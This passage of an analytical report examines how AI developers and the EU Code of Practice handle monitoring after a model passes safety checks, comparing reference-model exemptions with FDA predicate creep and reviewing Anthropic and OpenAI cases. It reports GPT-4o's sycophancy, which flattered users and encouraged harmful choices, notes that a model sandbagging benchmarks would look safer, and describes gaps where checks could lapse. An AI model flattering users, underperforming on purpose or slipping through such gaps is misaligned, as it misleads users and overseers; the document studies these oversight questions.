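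The exception for a forthcoming model can have a larger effect. If the company plans to release a more capable model in early August, it can skip the July report on the old one. After the release, the old model may no longer be among the company's most capable, which would end the six-monthly duty. It might then stay in use for years without a scheduled update. The Code doesn't specify how many models count as a company's "most capable", so a cautious company could keep reporting on the old one.

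Frequent releases make this likely. Anthropic published its results for Fable 5 in June 2026 and for Fable 5.1 in September. A six-month deadline for Fable 5 would fall in December, about three months after Fable 5.1 became available.

There are good reasons for these exceptions. The AI Office would learn little from a second copy of the same report, and in the weeks before a release the company's evaluators may do more good testing the new model. The Code also requires the original pass to include a safety margin for weaknesses in the evaluations, safeguards that stop working and later improvements in the model's capabilities. If the margin is generous and the monitoring is good, missing a scheduled report may not matter.

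The exceptions are riskier when the developer can't see how people use the model, for example because the developer has published the weights. The monitoring duty also ends when the developer stops offering the model, even if people are still running copies.

### How OpenAI applies the rules

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its legal obligations in the EU and California. It adopts the Code's exceptions but often states the duties more loosely.

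| Subject | EU Code | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months | The company sends an updated report | The company decides whether to update the report |
| Exception for unchanged models | Capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed | Capabilities have not *materially* changed |
| Exception for a forthcoming model | The company *will* release a more capable model in less than a month | The company *plans* to release one in less than a month |
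| Lighter-touch evaluations | The company *will* run them at suitable trigger points | The company *may* run them "from time to time" |

Because OpenAI's wording doesn't mention propensities, the company could retrain a model, make it more willing to ignore instructions but no more capable, and skip the six-monthly report that the Code would still require. The retraining might separately give OpenAI grounds to reassess the model. Companies also often postpone releases, so the difference between a plan and a release matters. If a new model slipped from July to November, the Code's exception would no longer fit the facts, but OpenAI would still have had a plan when it skipped the report.

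OpenAI gives two examples of triggers for lighter-touch evaluations: the release of an updated model and a reason to believe that a model's risks may have materially changed. Neither would lead the company to retest an unchanged model simply because time had passed. The framework's examples of grounds for a full update are also narrower than the Code's. They include a serious incident but not a near miss or an improvement in evaluation methods.

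OpenAI may still check its models as much as the Code requires. The framework is a public summary of a longer document, which may be stricter. OpenAI has also signed the Code, and the summary's looser wording doesn't change that commitment. But outsiders who want to hold the company to its promises can see only the summary.

Parts of the framework give strong reasons to keep checking. OpenAI treats any single measurement of a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use, so a finding that a model can't do something is provisional. OpenAI also thinks that monitoring after release may be a better defence than pre-release evaluations against harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to influence elections. Passing an evaluation would therefore be a poor reason to monitor less for manipulation.

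Before releasing a model, OpenAI starts with "scalable" evaluations, which it can run on many models. Their scores can help rule out that a model has reached a new level of danger. The company also validates the results with evidence that takes more work to gather, such as red-teaming by human experts and detailed evaluations by outside organizations. Running the scalable tests first saves expert time, but if these tests miss a dangerous model, the company has less reason to call in the experts who might have caught it.

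### Anthropic's regular risk reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary and covers catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in early December.

The company promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months covering all the models it offers to the public, which makes the policy broader than the EU Code's six-monthly duty. An older model stays in the reports as long as it is publicly available, even if it hasn't changed and a better one is about to replace it.

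Being included in a report doesn't guarantee that a model gets much attention, though. The policy allows Anthropic to analyse similar models together. In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the chapter on misalignment (AI acting against its developer's intentions) is nearly 60 pages long, excluding its appendix. It concentrates on Mythos 5 and a system called Model 2, and covers all the other models in about one page. This may be reasonable if the others are weaker and work in similar ways. The policy requires each report to include evaluation results for every model it covers, but it doesn't require Anthropic to rerun the evaluations.

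Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy set a schedule for testing. Until October 2024, the company had to carry out a comprehensive assessment after a large increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) or after three months of improvements made following initial training. It then extended the three months to six. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late, which had given staff time to improve them, and that a longer interval would avoid rushed work. This reasoning is sound, because rushed testing can produce a false pass. But the current policy, completely rewritten in February 2026, sets a schedule only for reports.

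Anthropic also promises to publish an analysis between regular reports in two situations. The first is when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it internally uses a model that it concludes could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or of automating research, and it then has 30 days from reaching that conclusion to publish. The policy doesn't require an early analysis after a serious incident with an existing model, a new jailbreak or a new use, so Anthropic can wait for the next regular report.

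The same delay can affect disclosure of changes to safeguards. Anthropic must either keep a safeguard consistent with its description in a Risk Report or disclose noteworthy changes, generally in a later report. Each report describes the situation on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic weakened a filter on January 2, the day after a report's coverage date, it could publish that report on January 31 without mentioning the change and publish the next one on July 31. The public might not find out for almost seven months. In the meantime, the policy requires only a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk.

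Anthropic makes a firmer promise about known chemical and biological weapons: to keep its protections, including red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence, at least as strong as they are now. This is close to a minimum level of checking that a clean record cannot reduce. Its weakness is that Anthropic can rewrite the policy, and the company issued five versions between February and July 2026. However, it must publish each new version, with a record of the changes, by the day it takes effect.

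Outside checks on the reports are mostly optional. The policy requires a full external review only when a report has significant redactions and covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request one. About once a year, a third party must check whether Anthropic has followed its own procedures, but it doesn't have to check whether Anthropic's conclusions about risk are right.

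The evaluation organization METR reviewed one part of the August report with access to private information, and published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. They disagreed about how close the models were to danger, which affects how much the models should be checked from then on. By the time the review came out, Anthropic had released newer models.

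### State laws in the United States

The research organization GovAI writes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that company policies such as Anthropic's served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the EU's AI Act.

OpenAI's framework also shows how one company complies with SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI publishes the framework, reviews it at least once every 12 months, documents its risk assessments in transparency reports and has a process for reporting critical safety incidents. It also promises to update a model's report when the case for safety weakens, but only for models subject to the EU's AI Act, and it describes no similar duty under SB 53. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in separate documents, so its regular Risk Reports go beyond what it presents as legal compliance.

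### The main duties by text

| Text and duty | Trigger | Interval or deadline | Exception | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code: monitoring | Release | Continuous until the company withdraws the model | Outside evaluators need no access to similarly safe or safer models | Commission's AI Office, under the AI Act |
| EU Code: new risk assessment | Reasonable grounds to think the case for safety is materially undermined | Before release for deliberate changes, otherwise within a reasonable time | The company can reuse parts that are still appropriate | AI Office |
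| EU Code: scheduled report | Passage of time, for a company's most capable models | Six months | Unchanged model, more capable model due in less than a month, or similarly safe or safer model | AI Office |
| EU Code: incident report | Known or reasonably suspected involvement in a serious incident | 2 to 15 days for the first report | Exceptional circumstances can extend the deadline | AI Office, and national authorities where applicable |
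| OpenAI: report update | Weakened case for safety, or passage of time for its most capable models | Decision every six months | Similar to the Code's, with looser wording | OpenAI, and the AI Office where the AI Act applies |
| OpenAI: lighter-touch evaluation | Updated model, or reason to think its risks have changed | None fixed | OpenAI "may" run them | OpenAI, and the AI Office where the AI Act applies |
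| Anthropic: Risk Report | Passage of time, for all publicly available models | Three to six months | Anthropic can analyse similar models together | Anthropic, with a yearly outside review of procedure |
| Anthropic: analysis between reports | Significantly more capable public model, or significantly riskier internal one | 30 days for internal models | Incidents and new uses of existing models can wait for the next report | Anthropic, with a yearly outside review of procedure |

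## Can a new model rely on an older model's pass?

Under the EU Code, a company can skip some checks on a new model by showing that it is no riskier than a model already accepted as safe. This saves effort when the two models are alike. But if a company compares each new model only with the one before it, small differences could add up to a large one that no outsider has tested. US regulators have let medical devices onto the market based on similar comparisons for decades, so there is some evidence about how well such comparisons work.

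### How a model qualifies

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the rules in Appendix 2 of the safety chapter. The company first needs a *safe reference model*, which it can treat as safe for a particular systemic risk, such as help with cyberattacks. The reference must meet three conditions:

1. Either it went through the Code's full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office, or it was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025.
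2. The company knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models. It assumes it for another developer's model only if the company has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
3. The company has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is unacceptable.

Under the first condition, an older reference model may never have had an assessment that meets the Code's standards. Without this exception, companies would have had no reference models when the Code began. The exception now matters little for the most capable models, which are far ahead of anything from mid-2025, but a company could still use it to compare a small, cheap model with an old flagship.

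The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for that risk if it passes three tests:

1. The company doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. On relevant lightweight benchmarks, the new model never scores higher than the reference, "within a negligible margin of error". The company may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
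3. The company knows of no difference between the models that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

In the second and third tests, the company must leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, such as measurement error. The Code doesn't set a numerical value for either margin.

The benchmark test makes sense when higher scores mean more danger, as with virology or hacking. It is much less useful for judging whether a model is likely to deceive people, and a model that deliberately scored badly would look safer. The third test covers differences in tendencies, but only those the company knows about, so it depends on how hard the company has looked for them.

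### What the company can skip

Besides skipping the free access for outside evaluators and the six-monthly reports mentioned earlier, a company with a similarly safe or safer model doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model under the Code. It also doesn't need independent experts to evaluate the model before release for the risks on which the model qualifies.

The company must still do its own assessment of the new model, decide whether the risks are acceptable, and monitor the model after release. It must also explain to the AI Office why both the reference model and the new model meet the criteria. The exemption therefore mainly removes outside checks and public information.

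The main argument for relying on an older model's pass is that testers' time is scarce. Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (Anthropic's names for its large, medium and small models) at the same time. If the company can show that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, most of the testing effort can go to Opus. Campos founded SaferAI, which rates companies' safety frameworks, and regards the Code as a major success.

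This could save considerable time. According to the Code, at least 20 business days is suitable for most evaluations. A team that tested the three models one after another would need about 12 weeks instead of four. It might do more good by spending the extra eight weeks on harder attacks against Opus, especially since a flaw found there might also exist in the smaller models.

This argument assumes that the largest model is the riskiest. The largest model is usually the most capable, but a smaller one may have more users, cost less to run in large numbers or be easier to jailbreak. The third test should catch such differences if the company knows about them.

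### Four models, each slightly more capable

Suppose outside experts have fully tested the model Heron, which scores 60% on a benchmark of dangerous hacking tasks. Its developer has concluded that its safeguards are adequate for any model that scores up to 65%. The developer then releases three more models, each scoring two points higher than the last, and treats each increase as negligible. It has some reason to, because on a benchmark of 400 independent questions, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so a real increase of two points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

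| Model | Score | Increase over previous model | Increase over Heron | Exempt if compared with previous model? | Exempt if compared with Heron? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 60% | n/a | n/a | No, fully tested | No, fully tested |
| Heron 2 | 62% | 2 points | 2 points | Yes | Yes |
| Heron 3 | 64% | 2 points | 4 points | Yes | No |
| Heron 4 | 66% | 2 points | 6 points | Yes | No |

If the developer can compare each model with the previous one, outsiders never have to test Heron 4, even though it is over the 65% limit. If every comparison has to be with Heron, the exemption ends at Heron 3, before any model reaches the limit.

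The Code probably requires Heron 3 to be compared with Heron, but its wording isn't conclusive. A model released since the Code's publication can be a reference only if it has "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". Heron 2 had no outside evaluation, which is normally part of that process. Elsewhere in Appendix 2, the Code refers to "exempted" parts of the full process that a company may later have to complete. This suggests that Heron 2 hasn't completed the full process and can't be a reference for Heron 3.

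The developer could reply that the Code requires outside evaluation unless a model is similarly safe or safer, so Heron 2 completed everything the process required and can serve as a reference. But the Code must be interpreted in light of its purpose, which counts against this reading because it would result in a series of increasingly capable models without outside tests. The AI Office could settle the matter by issuing guidance, since the Code must also be read in accordance with it.

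Even if the looser reading is right, the developer still has to compare each model's risks with the limits it has set, so it should notice that Heron 4 scores over 65%. The AI Office would also receive a justification for each exemption and could object. But all the measurements since Heron would come from the developer. If its staff were bad at drawing out the models' hacking abilities, Heron 4's true score might be well above 66%, and the developer would not have been required to let an outside evaluator check.

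The probability that a model is unsafe can also grow from version to version when scores don't rise. In the earlier example of the strong test, a 1% chance that an update had made a safe model unsafe was enough to make monitoring worthwhile again. If each new version carries the same 1% chance and the lighter checks miss the problem, the probability that the model is unsafe reaches 3.1% for Heron 3 and 4.0% for Heron 4.

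### When the reference model stops being safe

A reference model can lose its status, for example because someone discovers a dangerous ability that the original tests missed. The company then has six months to either find another suitable reference for the newer model or complete the checks it skipped.

If Heron lost its status in January, Heron 2 could therefore stay on the market until July without an outside evaluation, which is a long time at the current pace of releases.

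The company may have to act sooner under its separate duty to reassess a model when it has reason to doubt the case for safety. This is likely if Heron and Heron 2 share training data and safeguards, since Heron 2 could easily have the same flaw. If the problem is specific to Heron, six months may be reasonable. The Code doesn't cover chains, where Heron 3's status depends on Heron 2's. Heron 3's six months might start when Heron loses its status or only when Heron 2 does.

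### How medical devices rely on older ones

Most medical devices in the United States reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a *predicate device*, one already legally on the market. This often doesn't require a clinical trial. High-risk devices such as pacemakers usually need premarket approval, a fuller review in which the manufacturer must provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) counted 28,246 devices that received 510(k) clearance from 2008 to 2017, and only 310 that received premarket approval.

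The predicate may itself have reached the market through a comparison with an even older device. Small changes can add up over repeated clearances, which critics call "predicate creep". *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) traced the ancestry of the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot, and found 50 different devices in 15 of the FDA's product categories, including forceps and instruments for freezing tissue. A manufacturer can combine features of several familiar devices into a new kind of device and still claim equivalence.

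This went wrong in a well-known case involving a hip implant. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, found 95 devices in the implant's ancestry. As Lefkovich and Rothenberg recount, the implant combined three features from separate predicates. Nobody tested the combination in a clinical trial before the implant went on sale. It was later recalled because it shed particles in patients.

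The Code could allow something similar, because a model qualifies separately for each risk. A company might compare a new model with one reference model for biological weapons and another for cyberattacks. The third test requires the company to consider differences that could increase either risk, but the company might not foresee how the new model's abilities would work in combination.

### Whether problems pass from one device to the next

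Two studies published in January 2023 found that devices whose predicates had problems were more likely to be recalled themselves. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) examined 156 devices from the 510(k) pathway that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. Class I, the FDA's most serious category, covers defects with a high probability of causing serious harm or death. The researchers identified predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of those (44.1%) had a predicate with a Class I recall.

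Of the 156 devices, 104 later served as predicates for a total of 265 newer devices. Fifty of those 104 (48.1%) had at least one descendant with a Class I recall.

These percentages don't show how much a recalled predicate raises the risk, because every device in the original group had a serious recall. To measure this, the researchers compared devices whose predicates had Class I recalls with matched controls. The devices with recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall later (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4). Some of this difference may come from the type of device rather than the comparison with a predicate, since if a type is hard to make safely, both the old version and the new one are likely to have problems.

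In *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, Everhart, Sen and colleagues (2023) studied a much larger group of 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, 11.4% of them had been subject to a Class I or Class II recall. Devices that cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices whose predicates had none (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 15.8). The estimate is imprecise because only 0.8% of devices cited three or more such predicates.

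Everhart and colleagues also found more recalls among devices that cited many predicates and among those whose newest predicate was more recent. These effects were small, at 1.25 and 0.78 percentage points per standard deviation. The University of Minnesota's *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* suggests that the second effect may arise because recent predicates have spent less time on the market, so people know less about their safety. AI companies would often face this problem, since the most useful reference for a new model may be only a few months old.

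The Code is stricter than the 510(k) process about references later found to have safety problems. The FDA's rules allow a manufacturer to use a device with a Class I recall as a predicate, and don't require it to disclose that a predicate has an ongoing recall. Under the Code, a company can't rely on a model that it has reasonable grounds to consider unsafe, and it has to fix any comparisons it has already made to that model.

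### Fully reviewed devices have more recalls

Dubin and colleagues found that devices that went through premarket approval were recalled more often than 510(k) devices, which get a lighter review. They had expected the opposite, as would be the case if lighter review caused most recalls. At any given time after release, the rate of first recalls among devices not yet recalled (the recall hazard) was 2.74 times as high for fully reviewed devices as for 510(k) devices. For Class I recalls, it was 7.30 times as high. The estimated probability of a recall within nine years was 32% for fully reviewed devices and 13% for 510(k) devices.

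The FDA reserves full review mainly for devices that can do the most damage if they fail, and it more often requires studies and surveillance of these devices after approval. They may therefore have more recalls because they are riskier, because they are watched more closely, or both, so the difference in recalls doesn't show that full review makes devices less safe or that lighter review is harmless. A fair test of lighter review would compare similar devices that went through different processes, which is hard because the FDA chooses the process according to risk. The findings about predicates are more relevant here because they compare devices within the 510(k) pathway.

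Full review also leaves many problems undiscovered. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports on research into 193 high-risk devices with premarket approval, 68 of which (35.2%) had serious recalls, typically 2.6 years after approval. The main studies before approval had typically followed patients for only six to nine months. Even if an AI company never used the Code's exemption, a full evaluation before release would be a poor reason to stop checking the model afterwards.

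### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

The FDA clears most AI-enabled medical devices, such as software that helps radiologists read scans, through the 510(k) process. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined all 903 devices on the FDA's list by the end of August 2024 and found that 97.1% were cleared this way. Public documents reported a clinical performance study for 55.9% of the 903 devices, stated that there was none for 24.1%, and didn't specify for the rest.

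Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, identified 141 different primary predicates for machine learning-enabled devices the FDA cleared in 2024. All but four of these predicates had themselves gone through 510(k), and about a third didn't use machine learning. Half of the devices cited a predicate that had been on the market for 2.2 years or less.

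In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found that 60 of 950 AI-enabled devices (6.3%) had been recalled, in 182 recall events. Of these, 43.4% happened within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. After adjustment for manufacturer type, medical specialty and other factors, devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could issue clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming evidence.

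A newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), makes the link with clinical evidence look weaker. It used Windecker and colleagues' sample of 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Estimated chance of recall within a year for a typical device |
|---|---|---|---|
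| Reported | 505 | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| None | 218 | 7.8% | 4.9% |
| No information | 180 | 7.2% | 5.4% |

In the raw figures, devices without a study were three times as likely to have been recalled as devices with one. The last column gives the researchers' estimates for a common type of radiology device with no reported problems, where the difference is only about a third. The hazard ratio for missing information was 1.39, with a 95% credible interval from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are also consistent with no effect. Hardware mattered more, with recalls for 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices.

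The overall recall rates in these studies, 4.8% and 6.3%, are lower than the 11.4% that *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* found for other 510(k) devices cleared from 2008 to 2023. This comparison makes the AI-enabled devices look better than they should, because many are new and their problems have had less time to appear. Manufacturers can also fix software through updates that they don't label as recalls, and Lee and colleagues' study didn't count those updates.

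Recalls also depend on people noticing and reporting problems. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 38.9% of AI-enabled devices with reported adverse events had been recalled, compared with 4.0% of those without. Some of the devices without reports may have been safer, and some may have had problems that nobody reported.

### Where the comparison with AI models fails

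The FDA can ask whether a new medical device does the same job as its predicate because each device has a stated purpose, but general-purpose AI models have no single purpose to compare. Two models with the same benchmark scores may behave very differently on tasks the benchmarks don't cover, and attackers will search for those differences. The AI in most AI-enabled medical devices is also much narrower, so the devices' recall rates can't be used to estimate how often a general-purpose model would fail.

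For a medical device, comparison can replace a clinical trial. Under the Code, the company must still carry out its own risk assessment, so the Code's exemption is narrower in that respect. AI companies also know more about their reference models because they usually built them, while device makers may cite a competitor's product.

Recalls are a poor measure of failure for AI models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it within hours without announcing a recall, while a company that has published the weights can't take them back. The worst outcomes the Code is meant to prevent, such as a large-scale biological attack, may be so rare that a model's record in use would provide little evidence about them.

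The research on devices was possible because the FDA publishes information about clearances, predicates and recalls. Researchers couldn't easily do a similar study of AI models under the Code. The company sends its justification for the exemption to the AI Office but doesn't have to publish even a summary, so outsiders may not know which models relied on an earlier pass or whether those models later caused more problems.

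## Do AI developers check less once a model has passed?

AI developers don't appear to publish separate figures for what they spend on checking a model before and after release, so outsiders can't measure whether passing leads a company to check less. Outsiders can study how companies handled particular models, mostly from the companies' own accounts. Anthropic monitored one model more closely than another because of their test results, and in several other cases developers added checks after something went wrong. Much less information is available about models that passed and then caused no trouble.

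### What developers disclose about their effort

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, none of which measures spending. A few concern conduct after release, such as bug bounties and incident reporting.

The Future of Life Institute also sends companies a questionnaire. Its *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) asked how many full-time technical staff worked on each safety team. Anthropic named several teams, including alignment science and safeguards, but gave no numbers. The survey had six questions on outside testing before release but no similar set for after release, so even full answers wouldn't have shown whether testing declined.

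Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reported that 5.2% of the company's employees worked in security or related roles, just inside the 5–10% range that its policy called for. Security staff protect the company's systems and model weights from theft, so this figure doesn't measure how closely anyone watches the models.

By February 2026, Anthropic was offering up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most requests in a dangerous field. An average of more than 100 hackers a month had taken part in the programme since May 2025. Its cost depends on how many jailbreaks they found.

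Public information has also become scarcer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much AI companies disclose, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40 in 2025. It also reports major gaps in disclosure about what happens after deployment. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) notes that companies increasingly share information in private, so a company that publishes nothing about its monitoring may still be doing plenty of it. But a UC Berkeley assessment of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in April 2026 called for stronger controls after deployment, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reports.

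### Two models released together

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 after assessing whether either model could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It concluded that Sonnet 4 was not capable enough to cause concern, but it couldn't rule out the danger for Opus 4. As a precaution, it released Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 standard (ASL-3). Sonnet 4 stayed under the less strict ASL-2, like the earlier Sonnet 3.7.

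One test shows how close the decision was. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic reported that people with internet access but not Claude scored 25%, while people using versions of the models without safeguards scored 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4. Those scores were about 1.7 and 2.5 times the score without Claude, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times for the stricter standard.

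Opus 4 therefore scored below the threshold, but the margin of error was 13 percentage points either way. The top of its range, 76%, would be about three times the score without Claude, which is over the threshold. The top of Sonnet 4's range, 53%, would be only 2.1 times the score without Claude. Anthropic also had other evidence. For example, expert red-teamers noted that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in parts of the process.

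The two standards led to different monitoring. The table combines the measures Anthropic listed in its ASL-3 report with a promise it made in its announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*.

| Check after release | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of requests and answers | Classifiers that block help with biological weapons in real time | General automated detection of misuse |
| Review of past conversations | Slower, more accurate classifiers that look for jailbreaks | Not listed separately |
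| Bug bounty | Ongoing programme to attack the new classifiers | A bounty for universal jailbreaks |
| Searching forums and black markets for jailbreaks | Hired specialists | Not listed |
| Response to a new jailbreak | Strengthen the classifiers within days to weeks | No timescale listed |
| Further tests of weapons capabilities | Anthropic promised to continue them | No specific promise |

This is good evidence that a test result changed how closely a developer monitored a model. The models had the same developer and release date, so neither age nor a change in company policy can explain the difference. But Sonnet 4 didn't lose any checks by passing. It kept the same level of protection as Sonnet 3.7, while Opus 4 received more. The difference was probably sensible, since Sonnet 4 was less useful to someone trying to make a weapon. The new measures were mainly about weapons, so they don't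 show whether Anthropic watched Sonnet 4 less for other problems, such as deception. A list of measures also doesn't show how many hours staff spent on each model.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it had described the ASL-2 protections in less detail because it believed the models' limited capabilities kept catastrophic risk low. This is an unusually direct statement that a good result led to less attention, though it concerns how much Anthropic wrote about the protections, not how it operated them.

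### What happened to the extra checks

By February 2026, Anthropic had "de-emphasized" one part of the extra monitoring for ASL-3 models, the review of past conversations, because it hadn't found the results actionable enough. Passing an evaluation can't explain this change, because Anthropic had not ruled these models safe.

Anthropic had a clean record, though it didn't cite this as a reason either. It knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak since it introduced the new classifiers in May 2025, and it had originally expected that one might be available on up to one day in five. Reviewing fewer conversations makes this record weaker evidence, because one purpose of the reviews was to find jailbreaks that people were using without publicising them. Anthropic acknowledged a similar problem with its searches of private forums, where finding nothing could mean either that there were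 no jailbreaks or that the searchers hadn't got into the right places.

The company kept the bug bounty, which found several jailbreaks. It also ran a dedicated bounty before making major changes to the classifiers, including changes intended to reduce costs.

Testing followed a different pattern from monitoring. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model in February 2026, the company didn't repeat the two-day planning trial or the expert red-teaming for known biological weapons, and reported Opus 4's results instead. It reserves the expensive trials for less capable models that might qualify for ASL-2, because any model at least as capable as Opus 4 gets the stricter safeguards anyway. A developer may therefore test a model less and monitor it more because it already treats the model as dangerous. Looking only at test budgets could give the false impression that Anthropic had become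 less cautious.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, more than its policy at the time required. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* explains that the model wasn't "notably more capable" than Opus 4, so the policy didn't require new evaluations for catastrophic risks. The company ran automated tests anyway, along with an abridged version of its safeguards evaluations. Still, Opus 4.1 probably received less testing than it would have without Opus 4's results.

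### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update had made the model sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which ChatGPT celebrated hunger when someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations.

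OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update's automated evaluations generally looked good, and that users seemed to like it in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on small groups of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't identify sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers studying related issues, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. The company weighed the testers' unease against the positive results and released the update.

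OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25, and monitored early use and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that the model had a problem. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI therefore kept watching the update after it passed, at least for the first weekend. But this fault was unusually easy to find. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the fault was visible in many conversations. A fault that affected one conversation in a million, or that appeared only when someone asked about a dangerous subject, could easily have gone unnoticed that weekend.

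There is some evidence that OpenAI checked this update less because it expected little to change. It thought the update would be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance. It also reserved red-teaming for frontier models and risky new products. One lesson it drew afterwards was that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. But OpenAI didn't attribute the mistake to GPT-4o's earlier record, and the lack of a sycophancy test would have been a problem even for a model with no record.

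OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even without exact measurements.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing and add tests for sycophancy.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.
- It would explain the known limitations of even minor updates.

Most of these changes strengthen checks before release, although OpenAI discovered this fault after release. They should reduce the number of bad updates, but they don't commit anyone to keep looking for problems once the first few days have gone well.

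### Where scrutiny continued or grew

Anthropic has repeatedly reassessed models that were already in use. Its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) reassessed Opus 4 after its release but deliberately left out most evidence from after that release, so that the same reasoning could be applied to later models. Anthropic decided that the report also covered Opus 4.1, but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable.

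Later reports have corrected earlier ones. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from its models as very low. The company later disclosed that contractors had held 133 million chats with its models without the biological filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors gave feedback on the models through special platforms, which the February report hadn't considered as a source of risk. Anthropic raised its February rating from very low to low. The correction suggests that the company was willing to re-examine a good result, and that the original result covered less than readers would have assumed.

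Outsiders challenged the February report too. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk of AI automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticised the survey's sample size and how it framed its questions. METR objected to the evidence for a low rating, but the risk could still have been low.

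Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026, received much closer scrutiny because its test results were alarming. The Future of Life Institute says Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic held the model back from general release and started Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure critical software.

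Even when Anthropic restricted access to a model, it did not always know who was using it. After an outside tip that month, the company confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key and had used several models outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web, those models included Mythos Preview, and the contractors' method of access kept working for several weeks.

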